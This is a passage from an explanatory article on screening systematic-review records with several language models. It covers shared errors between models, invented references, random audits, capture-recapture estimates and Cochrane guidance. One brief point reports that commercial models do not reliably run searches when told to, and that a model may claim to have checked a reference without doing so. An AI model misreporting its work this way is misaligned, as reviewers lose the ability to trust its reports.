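Token costs also leave out most of the human work. The researchers trained the classifier on about four-fifths of the labelled records in each review and tested it on the rest. A team starting a new review would have to screen many records by hand to train such a classifier, and the benchmark doesn't show how well it would work with fewer labels.

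The prompt was also unusual, because it gave GPT-5.4 mini the name of the drug class and the number of records and included papers instead of real inclusion criteria. The model kept about 1,600 of the 2,544 records on ACE inhibitors, a group of blood-pressure drugs, and these included 40 of the 41 relevant papers. A model with proper criteria might gain more or less from the classifier.

GPT-5.4 mini's answers showed signs of doubt on 22% of records, either a stated confidence of low or medium or words such as "might" and "borderline". In a second pass, the program gave the model the classifier's scores for these records and prompted it to reconsider, but none of its decisions changed. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha take this as decisive evidence that language models can't resolve their own uncertain decisions.

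A software fault could also explain why no decision changed on the second pass. A second request on 22% of records should have raised the token count considerably, but the count stayed the same. The program stored answers for reuse and identified them by paper, experimental condition, classifier label and model, but not by pass, so the second request may have retrieved the first answer. If no decision changed, the overall results should also match those from the title and abstract alone, yet F1 rose by a statistically significant amount. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence against asking a model to reconsider.

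### Which warnings fail together

Self-consistency, stated confidence and a critic built on the same model all depend on what that model learned. If the model has firmly misunderstood a criterion, repeated runs will probably give the same wrong answer, its stated confidence will be high, and the critic will miss the error. In the answers Ding collected, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the science questions for every participant who tried them, even though the participants wrote their own prompts. More signals from GPT-4.1 would probably have exposed few of those errors.

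Switching to another company's model helps only partly. On 46 of the science questions, Ding looked at cases where GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong. They chose the same wrong option in 50% to 71% of these cases, depending on the Claude model, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. When the models shared an error, both usually gave the same answer on repeated runs. In those cases, neither comparing the models nor repeating the runs would have revealed the error. Each pair had only 12 to 15 shared errors, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant.

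Every signal can fail when information is missing. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast together failed to keep 32 relevant papers in one review, including 30 of its 55 paywalled papers but only 2 of its 16 open ones. Godhwani and Benrimoh, who examined these misses, suggest that the models' training data included more of the open papers. Many of the missed papers were also old, and older papers in the review had shorter abstracts, so a lack of detail may be the cause instead. More runs or a critic can't recover a fact that the abstract leaves out, and a classifier that uses the same abstract may do no better.

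A separately trained classifier adds information from the human decisions it learned from. Across the drug reviews, the share of records on which GPT-5.4 mini sounded unsure did not rise and fall with the share that the classifier labelled "maybe". This suggests that the two signals pick out different records, but the comparison uses totals for whole reviews, so it doesn't show whether either system was unsure about the records the other got wrong. A classifier trained on decisions that overlooked a certain kind of paper may also learn to overlook it.

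An extra signal is worth adding to an existing panel if it flags relevant papers that all the models excluded. None of these studies reports how many such papers its signal would have flagged.

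## Invented references and agreement between models

Agreement between models has worked best as a check on references. Language models asked for papers on a topic often invent references to works that don't exist. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that wasn't in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were invented.

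*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested whether agreement can identify real references. Ten models answered requests for papers in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language processing, with three runs of each request. A program compared the 69,557 citations with three databases and scored each match from 0 to 100 on title, authors and year. Naser counted a citation as real only if it scored at least 80. By that standard, the share of unverified citations ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

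| Who gave the title | Matched to a real work |
|---|---|
| One model | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three models | 91.8% |
| Four models | 92.1% |
| Five or more models | 97% |
| One model, in one of three runs | 28.6% |
| One model, in two or three runs | 88.9% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Naser reports 95.6% for titles shared by three or more models. This fits the table if the 91.8% covers titles shared by exactly three models and about seven in ten of the titles shared by at least three models were shared by five or more.

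Agreement between models helps identify real references because a real paper's title appears in many places, such as reference lists and databases, where different models can learn it. An invented title has no common source. A model makes it up from plausible words, so another model, or the same model in another run, will usually invent a different one. In contrast, two wrong keep-or-exclude decisions about the same paper must be the same, since there are only two options. Asking one model repeatedly is informative for the same reason as comparing models, although GPT-4.1 often repeated the same wrong answer on exam questions.

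Topaz and colleagues also found that invented references vary. In 50 of their passages, the missing reference was itself an invented one that had been published, and the models hardly ever reproduced it. The titles they gave had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.1% of the identifiers matched.

### Papers supplied in the prompt

Naser's figures probably overstate how well agreement works, because some of the prompts supplied the papers. The models had to recall papers from memory in one part of the experiment, but chose five from a list of candidates in another. The 69,557 citations appear to include both kinds. Prompts for recent papers produced 74.1% unverified citations and prompts for foundational papers 55.0%, yet the overall figure is only 41.7%, so many other citations must have had a much lower rate.

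The study's design supports the same conclusion. Each model received 1,212 requests for references, and half of them asked it to recall papers (101 topics, two kinds of request and three runs, or 606 requests). If the models chose five papers from a list in each of the other 606, about 30,000 of the 69,557 citations came from those lists.

Two models that copy a title from the same list agree even if neither recalls the paper. The listed papers were presumably real, so such agreements would raise the match rate for shared titles, and probably for repeated ones too. Naser doesn't report agreement separately for recalled papers, so the size of this effect is unknown. Copying may also explain GPT-5-mini's low rate of 11.4%. That model gave only 3,555 citations, and up to 3,030 of them could have come from the lists.

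### Near matches and obscure papers

Most of the unverified citations (58.3%) closely resembled real papers, scoring between 65 and 79. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64, and Naser describes these as corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. A model with web search checked a sample and found real papers for 71 of 75 citations scoring 65 to 79 and for 8 of 75 with lower scores. Accepting every citation that scored 65 or more would cut the overall unverified rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

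*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) calls one such error "title drift", where a model slightly rewords a real title so that it no longer matches any record. But wholly invented references also appear in published papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of invented references in papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists an article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" that the cited journal never published.

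Title drift makes agreement look like a better test of existence than it is. If one model gives a paper's exact title and another changes several words, the comparison can count them as two titles, each given by only one model. If near matches are as common among these single-model titles as among all unverified citations, and the sample check holds for them, then about 63% of single-model titles would refer to a real paper, instead of 16.5%. Agreement would still be a good sign that a paper exists, but it would add much less evidence.

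The filter also discards many real papers. Naser measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of titles two models share divided by the number of distinct titles in their combined lists. The index was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs. At 0.2, two lists of equal length have a third of their titles in common. If a model gives 100 titles, 60 of them real, a second model's list would include about 33 of them, of which perhaps 30 are real. A team that kept only the shared titles would lose the other 30 real ones.

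Requiring models to agree on a reference is most likely to remove the less famous papers. The papers that Naser's models cited correctly had median citation counts of 359 to about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the four fields. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that the titles models repeated most were well-known ones, such as the paper that introduced U-Net, a neural network for analysing medical images. A systematic review also needs less famous papers, including small trials that hardly anyone cites.

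### Inventions that recur

Xu and colleagues also measured how often models repeat invented references. They asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and obtained 331,809 citations, half of them invalid. For each model, they ran the same request again and calculated what share of the real references, and what share of the invented ones, repeated an earlier title. The last column below combines these shares with each model's overall rate of invention. It is approximate because the published shares are averages over many different requests.

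| Model | Invented, all citations | Repeats among real citations | Repeats among invented citations | Invented, repeated citations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | 58% | 23% | about 6% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 51% | 4% | about 7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% | 38% | 4% | about 27% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 95% | 35% | 2% | about 56% |

Every model repeated real references far more often than invented ones. But Hunyuan invented so many that more than half of its repeated references would still be false. Repetition is therefore a useful filter only for models that are often right. Even DeepSeek, the most accurate of the 13, repeated an earlier title in nearly a quarter of its invented citations.

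A prompt can lead different models to invent the same references. Grok invented all of its references on artificial intelligence, and manual checks showed that it had made most of them by combining example papers from the prompt. Another model given the same examples could combine them in the same way.

Software packages are the clearest case of different models inventing the same thing. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five recent models for Python and JavaScript code and checked the answers for packages that don't exist. Of the 2,282 invented names, 104 came from all five models and another 128 from exactly four. These counts pool about 40,000 answers per model, so models that invented the same name didn't necessarily do so in response to the same question. Even so, a package that all five models mention may not exist.

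Churilov suggests that models pick up informal names from the same tutorials, or apply the same naming conventions too widely. Package names are also shorter than paper titles, so there are fewer ways to get them wrong. More than half of the 104 shared names differed from a real package's name by a single character. An earlier version of the study wrongly counted 26 names that were correct code as shared inventions, because the name used in a program can differ from the package's own name.

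Published papers can also agree on a wrong reference. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that gave the same incorrect title for a paper on AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. The title probably came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, whose "cite" button returned it. The 16 papers therefore don't independently confirm the title.

Such copying could become more common as invented references accumulate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in four collections of papers and measured how much the share that couldn't be matched to any real work had risen since before language models came into wide use. From that increase, the study estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Google Scholar now has entries for a growing number of works that appear only in other papers' reference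 lists. The study's procedure counts a title as real if several papers cite it, so it could miss an invented reference that authors copy from one another.

### Whether a reference exists, is accurate and supports the claim

Agreement between models on a title is mainly evidence that the work exists. The reference can still list the wrong authors, and even an accurate reference may not support the sentence that cites it.

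Topaz and colleagues found that a model can cite real papers and still get most of their author lists wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied a real title with a working identifier about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of answers. Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references, but Sonnet did so in only 28.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had invented the rest. Two models could therefore agree on a real title and both get the authors wrong. Comparing their author lists might expose the error, since invented names probably vary between models, as invented titles do.

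Whether a paper supports a claim is harder to check. Zhao and colleagues think that citing real papers for claims they don't support is a more common problem than inventing references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites a test in which even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations. A team could ask several models whether a paper supports a claim, but the answer would be yes or no, so the models could easily agree on the wrong one, as they do in screening.

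The same problem arises if models vote on whether a given reference exists. Xu and colleagues had their 13 models check 100 references, half of them valid, with web search switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, scored 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. Models approving a title they were given is much weaker evidence that the work exists than models producing the same title independently.

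### Looking references up

A database search can directly check whether a reference exists. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this in steps. One agent extracts the title, authors and other details from a reference. A second compares them with references the system has already verified. If it finds no match, a third searches the web and a judge compares the details with the results. References that fail this comparison go to a final search of scholarly sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages.

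The researchers tested the system on references they had deliberately altered and on errors from real manuscripts. They labelled a reference "fake" if the work didn't exist or if any important detail was wrong, so the results don't separate invented works from real works cited incorrectly.

| Checker | Altered set: fakes missed, of 2,500 | Altered set: genuine references flagged, of 3,586 | Manuscripts: fakes missed, of 467 | Manuscripts: genuine references flagged, of 2,889 |
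|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 72 | 136 | 23 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | 216 | 0 | 101 | 1,379 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 3,364 | 118 | 756 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 621 | 511 | 116 | 412 |

Instead of looking references up, as CiteAudit does, a team could accept the verdicts that GPT-5.2 and Claude shared and have people check the references on which they disagreed. On the altered set, at most 25 fakes would escape both models, fewer than the 72 that CiteAudit missed. But people would have to check about 3,600 of the 6,086 references, nearly all of them genuine ones that Claude had flagged. On the manuscripts, the number of fakes that both models missed could be anywhere from 0 to 101, compared with 23 for CiteAudit.

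GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on the altered set but flagged almost half of the genuine references in manuscripts, where formatting is messier and details are often incomplete. Shi and colleagues also found that commercial models don't reliably search even when told to. A team that wants a lookup should therefore have a program run the search and keep the record it returns, rather than rely on a model's statement that it has checked.

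A quarter of the references that CiteAudit flagged in manuscripts were genuine, and that share would be higher in a bibliography with fewer errors. Its second step compares numerical representations of a reference and those already verified, and approves the reference at once if it is similar enough to one of them. A reference with one wrong author could pass this step because it is so similar to the correct version.

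### Agents that search before citing

Many agents now search the web before they cite anything, which should reduce invented references. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* points out that a model can still alter the details of a reference while copying them from a search result. Agents that use the same search tool can also miss the same papers.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers and asked for full entries in BibTeX, a standard reference format. All three models could search the web. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field, although details were missing (10.1% of fields) more often than they were fabricated (1.8%).

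Accuracy depended heavily on how well known a paper was. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Gaps in the search indexes probably explain part of this drop. On papers about artificial intelligence, all three models did worse for 2026 than for 2025. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% to 34.6%, and its training data ended before 2025, so the fall can't be due to the 2025 papers being better represented in that data.

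If several agents search the same index, they may all report that a new paper doesn't exist only because the index lacks it. The search tools do differ. On recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude. These averages don't show whether the models failed on the same papers, but they suggest that giving agents different databases could help more than having different models search the same one.

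Rao and Callison-Burch then had the models correct their entries against records from clibib, a program that fetches references through Zotero's translation server. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. Part of this gain may be circular, because the researchers had also used clibib to build many of the reference answers. An error in a Zotero record could appear in both the corrected entry and the reference answer, and the entry would count as correct.

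Agents also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems with web search. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3% to 13% of links were invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

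"Deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, had a pooled rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for simpler systems. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the deep-research links, and its rate was 13.3%, compared with only 3.5% for OpenAI's. The pooled rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

When three models could call a link checker and revise their answers, each model's rate of confirmed dead links fell below 1%. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. Adding more agents with the same checker would not settle those cases, because the same sites would block them too. Opening a sample of these links in an ordinary browser settled most of them, and 89% led to a page that was live or blocked only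 to programs.

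## Checking the records on which every agent agrees

In the example of 10,000 records, two agents whose errors correlate at 0.4 both exclude 8,300 records, including about 9 of the 200 relevant ones. The review finds the other 191 if people make no mistakes on the disputed records. To learn anything about the missing 9, someone has to read some of the 8,300 or use information that doesn't come from the agents.

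### Reading a random sample

The most direct check is to read a random sample of the records that both agents excluded and count the relevant ones. Lawyers use the same check when they search large document collections for evidence, and they call the share of relevant documents among those set aside "elusion". *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines it as FN / (FN + TN). In the example, elusion is 9 in 8,300, or 0.11%.

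A share this small is hard to measure. Suppose people read 300 of the excluded records and find nothing relevant. If the true share of relevant records were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper limit on the share is therefore about 1%. For any sample with no relevant records, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of records read. One percent of the 8,300 excluded records is 83 papers, so a review that found 191 relevant papers might have a sensitivity of only 70%.

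| Records read, none relevant | Papers that could still be missing | Lowest sensitivity | Chance of a clean sample if 9 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83 | 70% | 72% |
| 1,080 | 23 | 89% | 29% |
| 2,500 | 10 | 95% | 4% |

Putting an upper bound of 10 on the number of lost papers takes about 2,500 checks, more than twice the number of records in the human queue. The approximation slightly overstates the checks needed when the sample is a large part of the list, but an exact calculation still gives about 2,000. To show that the review had reached the 99% recall that Cochrane asks for, people would have to read about 6,400 of the 8,300 records and find no relevant papers.

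A team that has lost 9 papers will probably find some of them in a sample of 2,500 records. If it finds 3, the best estimate is that 7 remain, but there could be as many as 20.

Elusion is also misleading when reported by itself. In the Cochrane search on stroke units, 7 of 20,319 records were relevant, so an agent that excluded everything would have an elusion of 0.03%. Elusion is informative only when the team converts it into the number of relevant papers missed and compares that with the number found.

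In legal practice, a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion, the share of excluded documents that are relevant, with 95% confidence and a margin of two percentage points. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399". Two percent of the excluded records in the example is 166 papers, but that margin assumes the worst case, in which about half the excluded records are relevant. If a sample of this size contains no relevant papers, the loss is limited to about 10 papers. A team that quoted only the two-point margin, however, would not know its sensitivity. According to *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), vendors encourage this confusion by describing samples with a margin of error that doesn't apply to recall.

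Random checks take much less work when the agents have excluded fewer records. In the review of bone-implant design, two models jointly excluded 1,453 records that nobody checked. If someone had read a random 300 of them and found no relevant papers, the estimated loss would have been at most about a dozen papers.

The readers can make mistakes too. If a single reader overlooks 13% of relevant papers, the limit of 83 rises to about 95, and it rises further if readers tend to overlook the same papers as the agents. Readers who know that both agents excluded a record may also expect it to be irrelevant. A team can reduce this risk by mixing disputed and accepted records into the sample and hiding the agents' decisions. If the abstract doesn't show whether a paper is relevant, the reader needs the full text.

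Reading the most suspicious exclusions first, such as those where an agent stated low confidence, may turn up more wrongly excluded papers than reading a random sample with the same effort. But it gives no upper limit on how many papers were missed, because the records read don't represent those left unread. A team with enough time could do both and keep the two counts separate.

### Repeating the check until it passes

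Some legal teams use a rule called "accept on zero". They stop if a sample contains no relevant document, and otherwise they resume the review and later draw a new sample. Lewis and colleagues explain that repeating the test biases the result, because a team is more likely to stop when a lucky sample makes the search look better than it is.

Suppose two agents have jointly excluded 60 relevant papers among 8,300 records. A sample of 300 would contain none of them only 11% of the time, so a single test would usually reveal the problem. But if the team restores the relevant papers found in each failed test and then draws a new sample, it has about a 50% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, with most of the 60 papers still missing.

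Screening teams can easily end up reporting only their last audit, because after a bad one they revise the prompt, rerun the agents and audit again. Revising the prompt is sensible, but the final audit should use a fresh sample whose size was fixed in advance, and the team should report the result whatever it is.

### Estimating the total from the agents' overlap

Capture-recapture could provide an estimate without extra reading. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked. If half the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about half the population.

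With two agents, the relevant papers that each one finds serve as the two catches. Let a be the number both find, and b and c the numbers that only one or the other finds. People have to confirm which papers are relevant, but they would do this anyway for the records that either agent kept. The estimated number that both missed is

missed by both = b × c / a

In the example, both agents find the same relevant papers, about 169 of them, and each finds another 10.8 that the other misses. The formula gives an estimate of 10.8 × 10.8 / 169, or 0.7 papers missed by both, but the actual number is 9.2. The formula assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is what the team needs to check.

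| Error correlation | Relevant papers both miss | Capture-recapture estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 16.4 | 0.1 |

The estimated number of missed papers falls as the actual number grows. This happens because agents that make the same mistakes find nearly the same papers, and the formula gives a low estimate when the overlap is high.

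Real data show the same failure. In the experiment by Sanghera and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro found 187 relevant papers in common, Claude alone found 36 and Gemini alone found 18. The formula predicts that both models missed the same 3 or 4 relevant papers, but they both missed 30. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on the gaze records, it predicts 8 shared misses, but there were 21.

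The formula predicts 11 shared misses for the two human workflows on the gaze records, but the researchers recorded only 6. The true number may be closer to 11 because the full-text checks were incomplete. Capture-recapture is more useful when the two searchers make different kinds of mistakes, as a person and a model might.

With three agents, statisticians can allow for correlation between each pair, but they must assume that two agents' finds are related in the same way among the papers the third agent found as among those it missed. If this assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far too high or far too low, as it is for the two invented three-agent panels described earlier, which had the same error rates and pairwise correlations. The method estimates 19 shared misses instead of 5.7 for the panel where difficulty varied smoothly between papers, and almost none for the panel where all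 three agents missed the same 8.5 papers and otherwise erred independently.

The two-agent estimate is best read as a minimum when agents' errors are positively correlated, as they nearly always have been in the experiments so far. A high estimate is therefore a reason to stop relying on the agents, but the true value could still be high when the estimate is low.

### Planting papers that should be kept

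Most teams know some relevant papers before they start, from earlier reviews or from experts in the field. They can mix these into the list and see whether the agents keep them. If both agents exclude one of them, the team has found an error they share with little extra work, and the agents' stated reasons may show which criterion they misread. The check works well for errors that affect many papers, such as treating two alternative criteria as if both were required.

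Estimating sensitivity from the result requires more papers than most teams have. Lewis and colleagues calculate how many randomly drawn relevant documents a search must find to give 95% confidence that it finds at least 80% of all relevant documents. It must find 14 of 14, 21 of 22, 28 of 30 or 45 of 50. By the same calculation, showing a sensitivity of at least 95% requires finding 59 of 59. Showing at least 99% requires 299 of 299, which is more relevant papers than the example review contains. If the check requires a perfect score, one wrong label among the test papers can make it fail.

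These numbers apply to papers drawn at random from all the relevant ones. If 2% of records are relevant, a team would have to read about 2,950 records to collect 59 such papers. In one set of news articles that Lewis and colleagues used, a team would have to read about 410 irrelevant documents for each relevant one. Planted papers take little effort to collect because the team already knows them, but for the same reason they are not a random sample.

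The papers that experts remember tend to be well known, with clear abstracts in the field's usual vocabulary. A model's training data probably mentions them many times, and may contain an earlier review that lists them as included. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper. That score is a worse measure of the student's knowledge than the 68% another student gets without cheating.

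Suppose a quarter of a review's relevant papers are famous, and the agents jointly exclude 1% of those but 10% of the rest. Their true sensitivity is about 92%. If the team planted 59 papers and all were famous, the agents would have a 55% chance of keeping every one, which would lead the team to conclude wrongly that sensitivity was at least 95%. If the 59 papers were drawn at random from all the relevant ones, the chance of keeping every one would be about 1%.

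Better test papers include small trials that few people cite, studies published after the models' training data ends, and papers whose abstracts barely mention the topic. Papers that a team used as examples while writing the prompt are not a fair test of the agents, so the team should set aside some of its known papers from the start.

### Following references

Reviewers commonly look through the reference lists of the papers they include, and through later papers that cite them. If they find a relevant paper this way, they should check whether it was in the search results. It is a shared miss if it was there and both agents excluded it. If it wasn't there, the database search missed it.

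This check relies on researchers who read the papers and thought them worth citing, so it doesn't depend on how an abstract is worded. It could recover a paper like the one on time pressure in software engineering that two models excluded.

Reference lists can also serve as the second catch in capture-recapture. If they lead to 40 relevant papers from the search results, and the review had already kept 38 of them, its estimated sensitivity is 95%, which means the review in the example has missed about 10 papers. With only 40 papers, the true sensitivity could be as low as 85%. The estimate is also probably too high, since cited papers are likely to be easier for models to recognise. Reference lists are least useful for finding new studies and small trials that nobody has cited. If the agents missed a whole line of research whose authors seldom cite the included papers, following references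 may never lead to it.

### What Cochrane and allied bodies ask for

In a joint position statement for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, Flemyng (2025) and twelve co-authors allow review teams to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. The reviewers remain responsible for the result. They must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including decisions on study eligibility, and explain how they validated it. If they are unsure how a tool will perform on their topic, they may need to pilot it within the review. The statement does not set a sample size or a minimum sensitivity.

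RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers that the four organisations support, gives more detailed guidance. It sorts uses of AI into five categories, from acceptable to not acceptable. In the slides *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair, who helped to write the guidance, place any use of AI in screening in the category "requires validation within the review". The 2026 definition of this category, reproduced by Cochrane, allows a team to use the output if it has evaluated the AI's performance in that particular review and found it adequate, for example comparable to human performance. Thomas and Hair also advise developers and evaluators to write the prompt using one set of data and test it on another.

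"Comparable to human performance" is a vague standard. The example's final sensitivity of 95.4% is higher than the 87% of a single screener in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues but lower than the 97.5% of two. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng acknowledges that the field has not agreed on what is "good enough" and tells teams to choose their threshold before they test. For now, teams using any tool based on a language model must either check its output by hand or validate it within the review.

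Cochrane's evaluation project, CESAR, is testing two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, against conventional methods on 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. For screening, the study drops a tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80% or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, explains that these limits come from a survey of users, three-quarters of whom expected sensitivity above 80% and three-quarters below 95%. The survey had 92 respondents, according to Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*.

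These limits are designed to remove weak tools, so meeting them doesn't prove that a tool is safe. A tool that found 45 of 50 relevant papers would stay in the study, because its true sensitivity could be as high as 97%. One that found 180 of 200 would be removed, although both found 90%. To show that a tool misses few papers, a review team needs the lower end of the interval for its sensitivity instead. CESAR will also examine how errors affect the reviews' pooled results and the certainty of their evidence, which matters more to readers than the number of papers missed.

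The guidance is stricter about a related method, in which software ranks the records and people stop reading once relevant ones become rare. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by the company behind Nested Knowledge, quotes RAISE as calling the usual stopping criteria "largely overconfident". Cochrane (2026) reported in September that its AI methods group had contributed to updated standards for conducting reviews and was defining best practice for stopping criteria. Records below the stopping point raise the same problem as records that every agent excludes, because nobody reads them.

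A team that lets agents exclude records could meet the validation requirement with a calibration sample, a random audit or both. Both should test the agents as a group. For an audit, readers of the review need to know how many records every agent excluded (8,300 in the example with 300 clean checks), how many of those records people read (300), how many of those were relevant (0), and how many relevant papers could still be missing (83).
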